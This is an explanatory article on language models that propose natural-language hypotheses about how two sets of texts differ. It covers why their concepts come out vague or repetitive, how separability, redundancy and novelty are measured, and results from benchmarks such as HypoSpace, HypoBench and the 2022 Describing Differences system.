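# Getting specific and varied concepts from language models that propose hypotheses about text

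## What a concept proposer does and why its answers are vague and repetitive

A concept proposer is a language model that reads two sets of texts and suggests, in ordinary words, how they differ. The sets might be two chatbots' answers to the same questions, answers that human raters preferred and answers they rejected, or good and bad reviews of an airline. People can do this by reading, but slowly. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, gathered 675 such comparisons, containing 4.4 million texts in total. Word counts and topic models are faster, but they typically produce lists of words that someone still has to interpret (*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, 2026).

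A developer might have responses from two models, A and B, to the same prompts and want to know how the models differ. "A ends with a question to the user" would be a useful answer. Proposers often instead return "A is more helpful", list "more detailed", "more thorough" and "more comprehensive" as separate findings, or restate a difference in length that a word count would have revealed.

### From sample texts to a ranked list

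A concept is a short natural-language description of a property that a text can have or lack, such as "ends with a question to the user". A hypothesis is the claim that a concept is more common in one set of texts than in another, or that it predicts a label such as "preferred".

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that most systems follow. A program draws a few texts from each set and puts them into a prompt, from which the proposer suggests concepts. A verifier, which can be a second language model or a person, then checks a larger number of texts to see whether each concept applies. Finally, the program uses these verdicts to score the concepts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In the 2022 system, each prompt held five texts from each set, and 30 prompts yielded 60 candidates. The verifier checked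 each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the user saw the top five candidates.

The scoring depends on whether the texts come in pairs. If they do not, the verifier gives each text a 1 or a 0, and the score is the share of 1s in one set minus the share in the other. The judge prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instructs the model to answer no when unsure, and its authors accept any hypothesis with a difference above 1%. If two models have answered the same prompt, the verifier can compare the two responses directly. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, record +1 when A's response shows more of the concept, −1 when B's does, and 0 when the two are alike or the concept does not apply. The average over all pairs is the separability score:

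separability score = (pairs favouring A − pairs favouring B) / all pairs

Careful systems test hypotheses on texts that the proposer has not seen. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, show the proposer about 20 pairs of responses, then test its hypothesis on responses to other prompts, without telling the judge which model wrote each response. This catches patterns that existed only in the sample, but a hypothesis that is true and uninformative can still pass.

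### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose the developer has 100 response pairs and the proposer has suggested three concepts. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Favours A | Favours B | Neither | Separability score | Correct when it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more detailed" | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.60 | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| "longer" | 72 | 12 | 16 | 0.60 | 72 of 84 (86%) |
| "ends with a question to the user" | 30 | 2 | 68 | 0.28 | 30 of 32 (94%) |

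A program that keeps the two highest-scoring concepts keeps "more detailed" and "longer" and drops the question. But when the question appears, it is the most reliable sign of model A, and it is the only one of the three concepts that the developer could not have guessed.

The last column uses a distinction from *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), which splits a hypothesis's performance into frequency, the share of pairs to which it applies, and accuracy, the share of those pairs in which it points to the right model. The separability score is frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), so a concept can score high by applying to almost every pair. In the paper's comparison of a model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the copy gives harmful advice had 100% accuracy but only 3.4% frequency, which would give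 it a separability score of 0.034. Dunlap and colleagues discard concepts below 0.05, so they would have discarded the finding that mattered most for safety.

Three further terms describe what is wrong with the developer's list. Redundancy is the degree to which a concept applies to the same texts as one already found, or means the same. Suppose that 67 of the 70 pairs in which A is "more detailed" are also pairs in which A is longer, while 12 of the 30 pairs in which A ends with a question are not. Once "longer" is on the list, "more detailed" accounts for 3 new pairs and the question for 12. (An AI judge can also assess redundancy by meaning: the one in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) marks a concept as redundant if it is a near-synonym of an earlier one or if one of the two subsumes the other.)

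Novelty is the degree to which a concept is absent from a stated reference list, such as the concepts found so far, a predefined set, or what experts already knew. The list matters because a familiar concept can still be novel relative to it. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher who knows what surprise is but did not already know that it predicts clicks on headlines.

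A description is vague when it doesn't settle which texts it applies to. Two signs of this are that judges disagree about where it applies, or that it fits nearly every text. Dunlap and colleagues test for disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond chance, and drop concepts that score below 0.2. That threshold is lenient, and even two judges who agree that a response is "better" can do so without specifying what makes it better. Descriptions can also be too specific. Kempf and colleagues want concepts that fall between the extremes of "Model A produces better responses" and "Model A uses '|' more often".

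### Where the vague and repeated answers come from

Asking the proposer for more specific concepts does not always work. Dunlap and colleagues asked for "specific, mutually exclusive, and clearly defined axes", but in one comparison they still got three near-identical findings about length in their top ten. At least four separate things go wrong, and they need different remedies.

First, the proposer reads only a few texts at a time. The 2022 system used five texts per set because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but Dunlap and colleagues still work in batches of five and Pope and colleagues with about 20 pairs. In a sample of five pairs drawn at the rates of the example, A will be "more detailed" in at least three about 84% of the time, but will end with a question in at least three only about 16% of the time. A rarer behaviour,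 with a frequency of 3.4%, is absent from half of all samples of 20 pairs. The 2022 system addresses this problem by choosing the examples on which the two sets differ most. Another remedy is to have a sparse autoencoder process every text before a language model puts any feature into words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a numerical representation of a text as a few active features out of many.

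Verification can also filter out false hypotheses while letting vague ones through. Pope and colleagues tested their pipeline by secretly instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas and comparing it with the same model without the instruction. They ran the comparison separately on 35 groups of prompts unrelated to the persona. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a statistically validated hypothesis, but only 65% of the groups produced one that identified the persona. The other hypotheses typically named related but less specific traits, yet they still separated the two models well. Their AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random response from one model above a random response from the other, was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the hypotheses that identified the persona and 0.5 for guessing.

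Some of the breadth comes from the proposer itself. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, cite earlier work in which language models often gave overly broad or generic summaries when asked to describe what activates a part of another network. Kempf and colleagues found that a pipeline of language models consistently produced more abstract hypotheses than one built on a sparse autoencoder. For the same change in formatting, the first pipeline's hypothesis was that a model "uses tables", and the second's was that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. The second hypothesis isn't obviously better. To reduce breadth, VibeCheck proposes new concepts from residual examples, which the existing concepts misclassify, since a broad concept already classifies the easy cases correctly. Another system, BC-LLM, replaces one concept at a time and keeps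 the others fixed, and each replacement has to add something to them.

Proposers also repeat themselves because of how language models sample. Independent runs tend to return the same most probable answer, so running the proposer many times may yield few distinct ideas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the prompt called for a choice with equal probability among several options, but more than 94% of calls produced the same one. On some prompts, the gap between the most probable option and the others was too wide for any permitted temperature to close (temperature is the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words). Switching to a different model may not help much, since *The One-Word Census* (2026) finds that 105 models converge on the same one-word answers. However, *Fine-Tuning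 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models on some datasets are more varied than the target they should match.

None of those three papers had models propose concepts, so they explain the repetition only by analogy. The direct evidence is more modest. D5, the 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues, sometimes returned one finding in two wordings, such as reviewers complaining of "rude, unprofessional staff" and of "rude, unhelpful staff", and its metrics did not penalise this. In the persona experiment, about 23 of the 35 groups (65%) rediscovered the single injected change. Pope and colleagues therefore group hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together and keep one from each group. Inverse Constitutional AI, which extracts principles from preference data, also merges duplicates. Merging cannot add concepts to the list. If the developer merges "more detailed"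 with "longer", the question to the user can take the free place only if the proposer had suggested it. Developers can try to get it suggested by raising the temperature or by varying the prompt, as a method called Mixture of Concepts does.

A large known difference between two sets of texts can also keep a proposer from finding other differences. Often it is a confounder, a variable such as response length that is correlated with both a concept and the label and can make the concept look important. D5 tests this on 300 synthetic problems. In each, the two sets differed completely on a distractor, such as English against French, and less completely on the dimension of interest, such as sports against art. Without being told which dimension mattered, GPT-4 with a verifier named the right difference in 15% of problems. Stating the goal in the prompt raised this to 27%. These are 2023 models,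 and newer ones would presumably do better.

Statistical controls can do more than a prompt when the analyst can measure the unwanted variable. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a method for explaining preference data, controls for length. Conditional hypothesis generation includes groups the researcher already knows about, such as topics or periods, in the statistical model that guides the search.

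Sometimes the difference an analyst is looking for does not appear in the texts, and the proposer reports generic findings instead. Kempf and colleagues examined a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Neither of their methods detected the assumption. Both reported shorter, less detailed and occasionally broken responses, and the pipeline of language models also reported factual hallucinations. The researchers then found that the model had never stated the assumption in its responses to their prompts, so no proposer could have found it by reading them.

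### Why "helpful" explains so little

Suppose a proposer reads preferred and rejected answers and returns "more helpful". That is probably true, and judges might well agree on it, but it may not explain the preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a working paper from October 2026, compared what people say they want from an AI model with what they reward when they rate its answers.

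Chen and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important seven attributes were to them, including helpfulness, factuality, safety and creativity, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 rated responses. Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were stand-ins for the surveyed attributes (for helpfulness, the similarity of the response to the prompt). The other five measured things the survey didn't ask about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusal language. They then used a regression to compare the responses each participant rated for the same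 prompt, holding constant which model wrote them and where they appeared on the screen.

Length had the strongest association with ratings, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with 5.56 more points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusal language with 2.14 fewer. Among the stand-ins, relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, but cautionary phrases, the stand-in for safety, with only 0.05 more. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. This rose to 22.6% with the seven stand-ins added, 23.1% with the five unasked features added instead, and 25.6% with both.

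Participants' stated priorities explained little of this. Helpfulness had the highest average importance of the seven attributes (89.6 out of 100) and the smallest spread, so it barely distinguished participants from one another. People who gave an attribute higher priority did not, on average, reward its stand-in detectably more (the estimate was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). Those who ranked helpfulness higher did give more weight to relevance, but that result did not survive correction for seven tests in the main specification. Participants' concrete requests were more informative. Those who had requested shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, while relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about that weight.

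However, raters evidently do perceive something when they use abstract words such as "helpful". Chen and colleagues also measured each attribute by how strong other participants thought a model was on it. By that measure, people who cared more about an attribute rewarded it more, by 0.93 points on average, and the effect vanished when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute. These perceptions were weakly associated with concrete features. Participants judged responses with lists and headings more helpful, responses with refusals less helpful, and longer responses more factual and informative.

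When a proposer answers "more helpful", it can accurately describe how the preferred answers strike people without showing whether length, headings or the absence of a refusal went with the higher ratings. Someone who wants to correct a dataset needs to know which of these did. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* suggests that the list of concrete concepts need not be long. Across six widely used preference datasets, five to ten concepts such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers" accounted for much of the preference signal.

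Knowing an individual's wishes gave little or no practical gain. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8% of unseen response pairs in the right order. Adding a person's concrete feedback raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while weighting the text features by that person's importance ratings lowered it by 0.23 points. Using a better general model raised it by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues did not study a proposer, and the responses came from 2023 models with a cap on length. They also used crude stand-ins, such as a count of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. A fact-checker reading the same answers might find that accuracy matters to raters much more than this count suggests.

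## Counting distinct concepts: HypoSpace and tests on real text

To tell whether a technique yields new concepts, we have to decide which of its proposals count as the same. This is hard with real text because nobody has a complete list of the ways two sets of texts differ. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by giving language models puzzles small enough for a program to list every valid answer.

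### Validity, uniqueness and recovery

Each HypoSpace puzzle has several answers that fit the same observations, and the model's task is to find as many of them as possible. The puzzles come from three domains:

- **Causal graphs.** The model learns what happens when someone perturbs single nodes of a hidden network, for instance that changing C affects B. It proposes a set of arrows between the nodes that would produce all the observed effects. Two graphs are the same if they have the same arrows.
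- **Block structures.** The model receives the outline of some stacked blocks as it looks from above and proposes a 3D structure with that outline and no floating blocks. Two structures are the same if they fill the same positions.
- **Genetic interactions.** The model learns whether two parents and their offspring show a trait and proposes a logical expression, such as "mother AND father", that fits the cases. A program treats trivial rewrites, such as "father AND mother", as the same expression.

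The model makes N proposals, where N is usually the number of valid answers. Chen and colleagues then compute three measures:

validity = valid proposals / N

uniqueness = proposals that differ from all earlier ones / N

recovery = valid proposals that differ from all earlier ones / number of valid answers

Suppose the outline shows two occupied squares, and each stack can be one or two blocks high. The four valid structures have heights (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). A model proposes (1,1), then (2,1), then (1,1) again, and finally a structure with a block floating above the left square. Three of the four proposals are valid, so validity is 75%. Three differ from everything before them, so uniqueness is also 75%. The model found two of the four valid structures, so recovery is 50%.

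If the model had proposed a second floating structure instead of repeating (1,1), uniqueness would have risen to 100%, validity would have fallen to 50%, and recovery would have stayed the same. Uniqueness counts new invalid proposals as well as new valid ones, so it means little without validity.

### Results as the number of valid answers grows

Chen and colleagues tested seven models at three levels of difficulty, with more valid answers at the higher levels. Here are the results for three of the models, from the easiest level to the hardest, in percent:

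| Domain | Model | Validity | Uniqueness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | GPT-5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 99.2 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 100 → 98.2 | 98.2 → 81.2 | 98.2 → 79.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 73.8 → 72.8 | 83.2 → 22.9 | 60.9 → 6.7 |
| Block structures | GPT-5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 98.8 | 100 → 98.8 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3 → 99.0 | 100 → 86.2 | 96.3 → 85.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 63.0 → 19.4 | 96.3 → 57.9 | 59.3 → 14.3 |
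| Genetic interactions | GPT-5 | 100 → 65.1 | 100 → 49.9 | 100 → 48.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.9 → 41.0 | 82.9 → 36.6 | 82.9 → 36.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 88.4 → 68.1 | 38.1 → 21.1 | 38.1 → 14.1 |

The researchers report that validity often stays high while uniqueness and recovery fall, which they call mode collapse. The clearest case is GPT-4o on causal graphs. Its proposals were about as valid at the hardest level as at the easiest, but it kept repeating the same ones, and recovery fell to 6.7%. Checking only whether the answers were correct would not have revealed this problem.

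The summary fits the genetic puzzles less well, since GPT-5's validity there fell by a third. It also doesn't fit Claude Opus 4's results on causal graphs, where uniqueness rose slightly, from 86.2% to 90.0%, while validity fell from 89.3% to 59.3%. The model's recovery fell from 77.5% to 51.1% because of wrong answers, not repetition. On the hardest block puzzles, about 81% of GPT-4o's proposals were invalid and 42% were repeats, although Chen and colleagues name duplicates as the dominant failure, particularly for models without explicit reasoning.

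It also matters whether the models could see their earlier answers. The paper calls the samples independent in one place, but its formulas for the three domains include the history of proposals in the model's input. The results suggest that the models did have the history. The hardest block puzzles have 27 valid structures, and a model that drew 27 times, independently and with equal probability, would find only about 64% of them on average. GPT-5 found 98.8%. So a low uniqueness score in HypoSpace probably means that a model repeated answers that were already in its prompt, which is a worse failure than repeating itself across separate runs. (The decoding settings were fixed, so the experiment can't show what a higher temperature would do.)

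The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest were already near the maximum score in two of the three domains, so newer models may repeat themselves only on larger puzzles. The counts also depend on how the program decides that two hypotheses are the same. In the genetic puzzles, "mother" and "mother OR (mother AND father)" give the same result for every pair of parents, but the program doesn't simplify such expressions and would count two hypotheses. That is defensible if the expressions stand for different mechanisms, but someone who only wants to predict the trait would count them as one.

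### Four measures of redundancy for real text

Recovery can't be calculated for two sets of chatbot responses, because nobody knows how many valid concepts there are. A verifier can still check whether each concept separates the sets, which measures a form of validity. To measure uniqueness, a researcher first needs a rule for when two concepts are the same.

Such a rule is easier to write for hypotheses with a fixed structure. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which systems look for hypotheses about large tables of data. It treats two hypotheses as distinct if they involve different variables, a different form of relationship or different conditions. Changing only the wording, or the direction or size of the effect, does not make a new hypothesis. The benchmark removes duplicates before it computes the share of correct proposals, so a system can't raise its score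 by repeating a safe answer. A concept such as "ends with a question to the user" has no list of variables to compare, so researchers have to rely on less direct measures.

A program can compare the wording of two descriptions by counting the words they share or by comparing numerical representations of them. This takes little computation and needs no texts. However, "ends with a question to the user" and "closes by asking what the reader wants next" describe the same behaviour in almost entirely different words, while "ends with a compliment to the user" differs from the first description by one word and is another concept. Numerical representations would probably handle the paraphrase better than a word count, but someone still has to choose how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same concept.

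**Correlation between labels** does not depend on wording. The verifier applies both concepts to the same texts, and a program computes how strongly the two columns of 1s and 0s correlate. The paraphrases about questions would get nearly the same labels, so this measure would detect them.

Merging concepts by correlation goes wrong when two different concepts often occur together. Suppose that, of 100 responses, 40 have headings, 40 end with a summary, and 36 have both. The correlation is 0.83, so a program that merges everything above 0.8 would treat headings and summaries as one concept. But a developer can remove the summaries and keep the headings, and may need to know which of them users like. Only the eight responses in the sample that have one without the other could help separate the two.

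This problem is extreme in HypoSpace. An expression for a genetic puzzle is valid if it fits every case the model has observed, so all valid expressions agree on those cases. Merging concepts by label agreement on those cases would therefore combine all the answers into one. Verifier errors have the opposite effect, because they lower the correlation between concepts that are the same.

**A judge**, either a language model or a person, can read two descriptions and answer "same", "related" or "distinct". A good judge would match the two versions of the question and keep headings apart from summaries. But a judge who reads only the descriptions doesn't know how they apply to the texts. The judge would presumably call "longer" and "more detailed" "related", which doesn't settle whether to keep both. In the example with 100 response pairs, "more detailed" added only three pairs to those that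 "longer" already covered.

A stricter rule that also removes subsumed concepts, like the one in *Retrieval is Enough*, can remove the more useful of two concepts. If "engages the user" is already on the list, the rule could remove "ends with a question to the user".

**Significance in a joint regression.** The last measure concerns what each concept adds to a prediction. An analyst takes an outcome, such as the rating of a response, and fits all the concepts at once:

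rating = b₀ + b₁ × concept 1 + b₂ × concept 2 + … + error

The coefficient b₁ estimates how the rating differs between responses with and without concept 1 when the other concepts are the same. If concept 1 only repeats information in the others, b₁ should be close to zero. The analyst counts the concepts whose coefficients differ significantly from zero. Researchers have also used this count to compare two methods for explaining preferences.

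This test can miss concepts that are correlated with each other. Suppose there are 400 responses, all variables have a standard deviation of 1, and "more detailed" and "more thorough" each have a correlation of 0.20 with the rating and of 0.95 with each other. If the analyst fits either concept alone, its coefficient is 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is clearly significant. If the analyst fits both, each coefficient is about 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.16, so neither is significant. The standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2, because few responses show one concept without the other. The count of significant concepts is therefore zero, even though a joint test of the two would show that they predict the rating.

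More data doesn't necessarily correct the count. With 40,000 responses and the same correlations, the standard errors would fall to about 0.016, and both concepts would be significant. If the two descriptions imperfectly measure one underlying property, the right count is one, but the test gives zero in the small sample. It gives two in the large sample because each description corrects some of the other's errors.

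The four measures fail in different ways, so it is useful to see where they disagree. If a judge calls two concepts distinct but their labels correlate at 0.9, the next step is to read the texts to which only one concept applies, or to collect more such texts. A count of distinct concepts from one measure would not show this disagreement.

### Recovering planted hypotheses in HypoBench

Researchers can also restore an answer list by generating the texts themselves. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) does this for five synthetic domains and also includes seven tasks with real data. For each synthetic domain, the researchers choose some hidden features and a rule that turns them into a label, then generate texts that express the features. In one domain, a tweet might mention opposition to corporate tax cuts and support for social justice, and the label is the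 party its writer will vote for. The proposer is given only the texts and labels, so it has to find the features before it can work out how they affect the label.

The main score on these datasets is the hypothesis discovery rate:

discovery rate = (planted features found / all planted features) × average correctness of their relationships to the label

A system that finds three of five features and describes their effects with an average correctness of 0.8 scores 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. GPT-4o does the matching and rates the correctness.

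All the models in this comparison used HypoGeniC, a method that proposes new hypotheses when the existing ones fail on difficult examples. On the easiest datasets, with one feature and no noise, the best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, found 93.8% of the planted hypotheses. Its rate fell to 40.0% when the researchers flipped some of the labels at random, and to 38.3% when they added irrelevant features. Rules that combine two features weren't a problem, and two of the four models did better on them than on single features. With deeper combinations every model's rate dropped, and the best reached only 38.8%. These are older models, but the stronger reasoning model o3 averaged 52% on a subset of the synthetic datasets, which suggests that the benchmark was still difficult for it.

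A high discovery rate does not always show that a proposer learned something from the texts, because some planted hypotheses, such as "students with an A in maths are admitted", are easy to guess. Liu and colleagues also asked four models for hypotheses without showing them any examples, only the task description. All four recovered more than half of the planted hypotheses on the easiest versions of the college admission and shoe sales tasks, but less than 20% on voting and personality.

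The researchers therefore reversed the admission rules, so that students with an F got in. Three of the four models could still find the reversed rules in the simplest datasets, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% as the datasets became more complex. Evidently, a model that can guess the usual rule can still struggle to find an unusual one in the data. This is a reason to include at least some planted differences that nobody would guess when testing concept proposers.

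The discovery rate also measures only recall. A system that returned five planted features in four wordings each would score the same as one that returned each feature once, and adding a hundred false hypotheses would not lower either score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat accuracy on unseen examples as their primary measure, but a list of near-duplicates can also yield accurate predictions.

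HypoBench provides some evidence about how well a model judge can match hypotheses. Two people checked 100 pairs of planted and proposed hypotheses without seeing the model's scores. Their judgments of whether a proposal contained the planted feature agreed with a kappa of 0.80, and the model's agreed with theirs at 0.71. The model's agreement is respectable, although matching a proposal to a known feature is probably easier than comparing two vague proposals.

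### 240 hypotheses and 93 claims

Each run of a proposer can look varied even when separate runs produce mostly the same ideas. The best numbers on this come from a pre-registered study, *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, November 2026). Its hypotheses are about neural networks rather than text, but a program can check every one against NAS-Bench-201, a table of the accuracy of 15,625 small networks on three image datasets. A typical hypothesis is that adding a certain operation to one connection helps less when another connection is missing. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 are true.

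In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet made ten claims in each of 24 runs per arm. In the direct arm, it proposed only those ten. In the harness arm, it drafted 30 and then, in a separate call, kept ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. In the ablation arm, it drafted 30 with the same prompt as in the harness arm but kept the ten most likely to be true. The researchers repeated the direct arm because the first batch was two days older than the harness runs.

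| Arm | Distinct claims in 24 runs | Of which true | True share, each claim counted once | True share, average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 93 | 68 | 73% | 83% |
| Direct, first batch | 62 | 41 | 66% | 79% |
| Direct, second batch | 76 | 49 | 64% | 74% |
| Ablation | 41 | 33 | 80% | 82% |

Claims almost never repeated within a run, and each arm had about ten distinct claims per run. Across runs, however, the roughly 240 hypotheses in each arm contained only 41 to 93 distinct claims. There were enough possible claims for more variety. Random picks from all 1,740 would have given about 225 distinct claims, and random picks from only the 198 true ones would have given about 141. Measuring uniqueness only within runs would have made all four arms look equally varied.

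The ablation also shows that a larger draft did not in itself bring more variety. The ablation started from pools much like the harness's but ended with fewer than half as many distinct claims, because it kept choosing the same safe ones. The selection rule accounts for the difference, but it isn't clear which part of the rule was responsible, because it told Sonnet both to choose claims that other models would doubt and to keep the claims diverse.

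The main result also depended partly on repeated claims. Yang and Shi scored each claim as 1 if true and 0 if false, minus the calibrated probability that a panel of other models had assigned to it. The harness beat the first direct batch by 1.77 per run on this score. When each distinct claim counted only once per arm, the gain fell to 0.60. Without the ten claims that contributed most, it was 0.07. The largest contribution came from a false claim that direct generation made often and the harness avoided. That claim missed the threshold for truth by 0.07 percentage points on one dataset.

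The uncertainty also grew, with the 90% interval for the gain widening from 1.30–2.25 when the researchers resampled only the runs to 0.38–3.30 when they resampled the claims too. Resampling only the runs counts each run as new evidence, even when it repeats the previous run's claims. The gain remained above zero in the main analysis, but not when the researchers used Sonnet's own probabilities in place of the panel's. Anyone who runs a concept proposer many times and tests its hypotheses faces the same problem, because 24 runs that all return "more detailed" provide one hypothesis to test.

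Removing duplicates can also weaken a comparison between methods. In another part of the study, GPT-6 Astra made claims after reading the results of 100 small experiments, and on a second benchmark it beat a baseline of selected claims by 0.94 per run. But after the researchers merged equivalent wordings, the baseline had 5.5 distinct claims per run and GPT-6 Astra had 7.8, so the baseline had fewer chances to score. The advantage per distinct claim was no longer significant.

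### New compared with what?

The measures above support claims of novelty relative to different reference lists.

If the list consists of the concepts already found, a concept is novel when it is not redundant with them. HypoSpace's uniqueness metric measures this directly, and the four measures used on real text are proxies for it. The joint regression supports a narrower claim than the other three, that a concept helps predict the outcome once the earlier ones are in the model. A concept can fail that test and still describe something that no earlier concept does.

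The list can also be a predefined set, such as the seven attributes in the PRISM survey. A judge can then compare each proposal with each entry, and a regression that includes the entries can show whether the proposal predicts anything beyond them. Recovery and HypoBench's discovery rate are higher when proposals match the list, so they don't measure this kind of novelty. *Searching for What Matters* scores recovery and correctness separately. A proposal counts as recovered only if it matches a planted hypothesis, but it can count as correct without matching any if an experiment on the hidden model behind the data supports it.

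Novelty to experts is the hardest to establish, and neither a uniqueness score nor a regression is evidence of it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant literature and had it rate the novelty of hypotheses from 1 to 5. The averages for different methods and models ranged from 1.96 to 2.97. For every model, the highest average came from a method that revises hypotheses using the examples they misclassify. The researchers did not check these ratings against human ratings and call them preliminary.

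Yang and Shi measured surprise to a panel of language models, and they state that this does not measure surprise to experts or relative to the literature. They also tried optimising a harness for a judge's ratings of novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The optimised harness avoided two types of claim that experts would find obvious but that were most often true.

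The researchers' first measure of surprise had a fault that they missed in three rounds of confirmation. They had asked each model on the panel only for the probability that an effect was higher under some condition, and treated the remainder as the probability that it was lower. The remainder also included the chance of no difference, so claims of a lower effect always looked expected. On the second benchmark, 60 claims could be worded in two equivalent ways, and for at least 41 of them only one wording counted as surprising. When the researchers asked about all three outcomes, the two wordings differed by a median of 3 points, and the gains in surprise that they had confirmed for Claude models disappeared.

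## Choosing contrasting examples: the Describing Differences system

A small random sample can miss a rare behaviour, and it can also contain texts that mislead the proposer. If 30% of model A's responses end with a question, an accurate description of that difference will probably still be false of most A responses in the sample. Zhong and colleagues expected such texts to confuse the proposer, so their 2022 system, Describing Differences, looks for the texts that contrast most.

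### From a classifier to five descriptions

The system works in four steps:

1. **Train a classifier.** The researchers fine-tune RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019, to predict which of the two sets a text came from.
2. **Form three pools.** The first pool holds the 5% of texts about which the classifier is most confident, the second holds the top 20%, and the third holds all the texts.
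3. **Propose.** From each pool, the system draws ten random samples of five texts per set. GPT-3 reads each sample and twice completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". This gives 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 hypotheses.
4. **Verify.** A second model ranks the hypotheses on 400 random pairs of texts, and the user sees the top five.

The third pool contains every text, so a third of the hypotheses come from ordinary random samples. This partly protects the system against a classifier that picks misleading examples.

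The researchers also restrict what GPT-3 can write. Without restrictions, a typical completion would be "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This contains two claims, and a verifier can't check the second by looking at one text from group 1. So the system blocks words like "group" and stops the completion at the first comma or full stop.

The verifier estimates a hypothesis's classification accuracy. Let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people consider the concept truer of text x₁ than of text x₀, and 0 otherwise. Then

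CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)], where x₁ is a random text from set 1 and x₀ is a random text from set 0

Asking people about every pair would be expensive, so a question-answering model called UnifiedQA takes their place. It answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" twice, with the two texts in opposite orders. If V is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the estimate for one pair is

½ × (V(x₁, x₀) − V(x₀, x₁) + 1)

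When the model answers yes in both orders, the pair contributes ½ to the estimated accuracy, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't help a hypothesis. The difference between the two answers is +1, 0 or −1 for each pair, and the separability score is the average of these differences. The estimated accuracy is therefore (1 + separability score) / 2. In the earlier example with 100 response pairs, "ends with a question to the user" had a separability score of 0.28, so its estimated accuracy was 0.64.

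The 400 pairs come from the full sets, not from the confident 5%. This matters because a description can fit every extreme example and almost nothing else. A concept that holds for 5% of the texts in one set and none in the other has an accuracy of only 0.525, so the ranking would probably remove it.

### What the 54-task test compared

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described the positive class, for example as "is about sports". The system received the positive and negative texts and had to describe the difference. The researchers rated its five descriptions by hand, without knowing which version of the system had written them, and counted only the best one. They considered a description close if its meaning was mostly the same as that of a human description, or slightly different, such as "is about sports team" instead of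 "is about sports".

Some versions used a proposer fine-tuned for the task. The researchers curated 302 hypotheses with GPT-3's help, had GPT-3 write texts that fit each one, and paid crowdworkers to check them. Each training prompt contained five texts that fit a hypothesis and five that didn't.

| Proposer | Verifier ranks the results | Tasks with a close description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie (13 billion parameters), untuned | No | 4 of 54 (7%) |
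| GPT-3 Curie, untuned | Yes | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| GPT-3 Curie, tuned | Yes | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion parameters), tuned | Yes | 41 of 54 (76%) |
| Fixed list of the training hypotheses | Yes | 10 of 54 (19%) |

The first four rows add verification, tuning and model size one at a time, and each made a large difference. Judging by the last row, the tuned proposer had not merely memorised its training hypotheses. The fixed list still did better than the untuned proposer without a verifier, so choosing contrasting examples was not enough to make a weak proposer useful.

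Neither these comparisons nor those in the appendices vary how the system chooses examples. The appendices show how the results change when the user sees between one and five descriptions, but include no version that uses only random examples. The researchers also don't report how many of the winning descriptions came from each pool, which would have been an easy, if imperfect, check. The improvement from 7% to 76% is therefore not evidence that choosing contrasting examples works.

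Tuning may also have made the proposer depend more on well-chosen examples. Each training prompt showed a perfect contrast, which real samples rarely do. Samples from the most confident 5% probably come closest.

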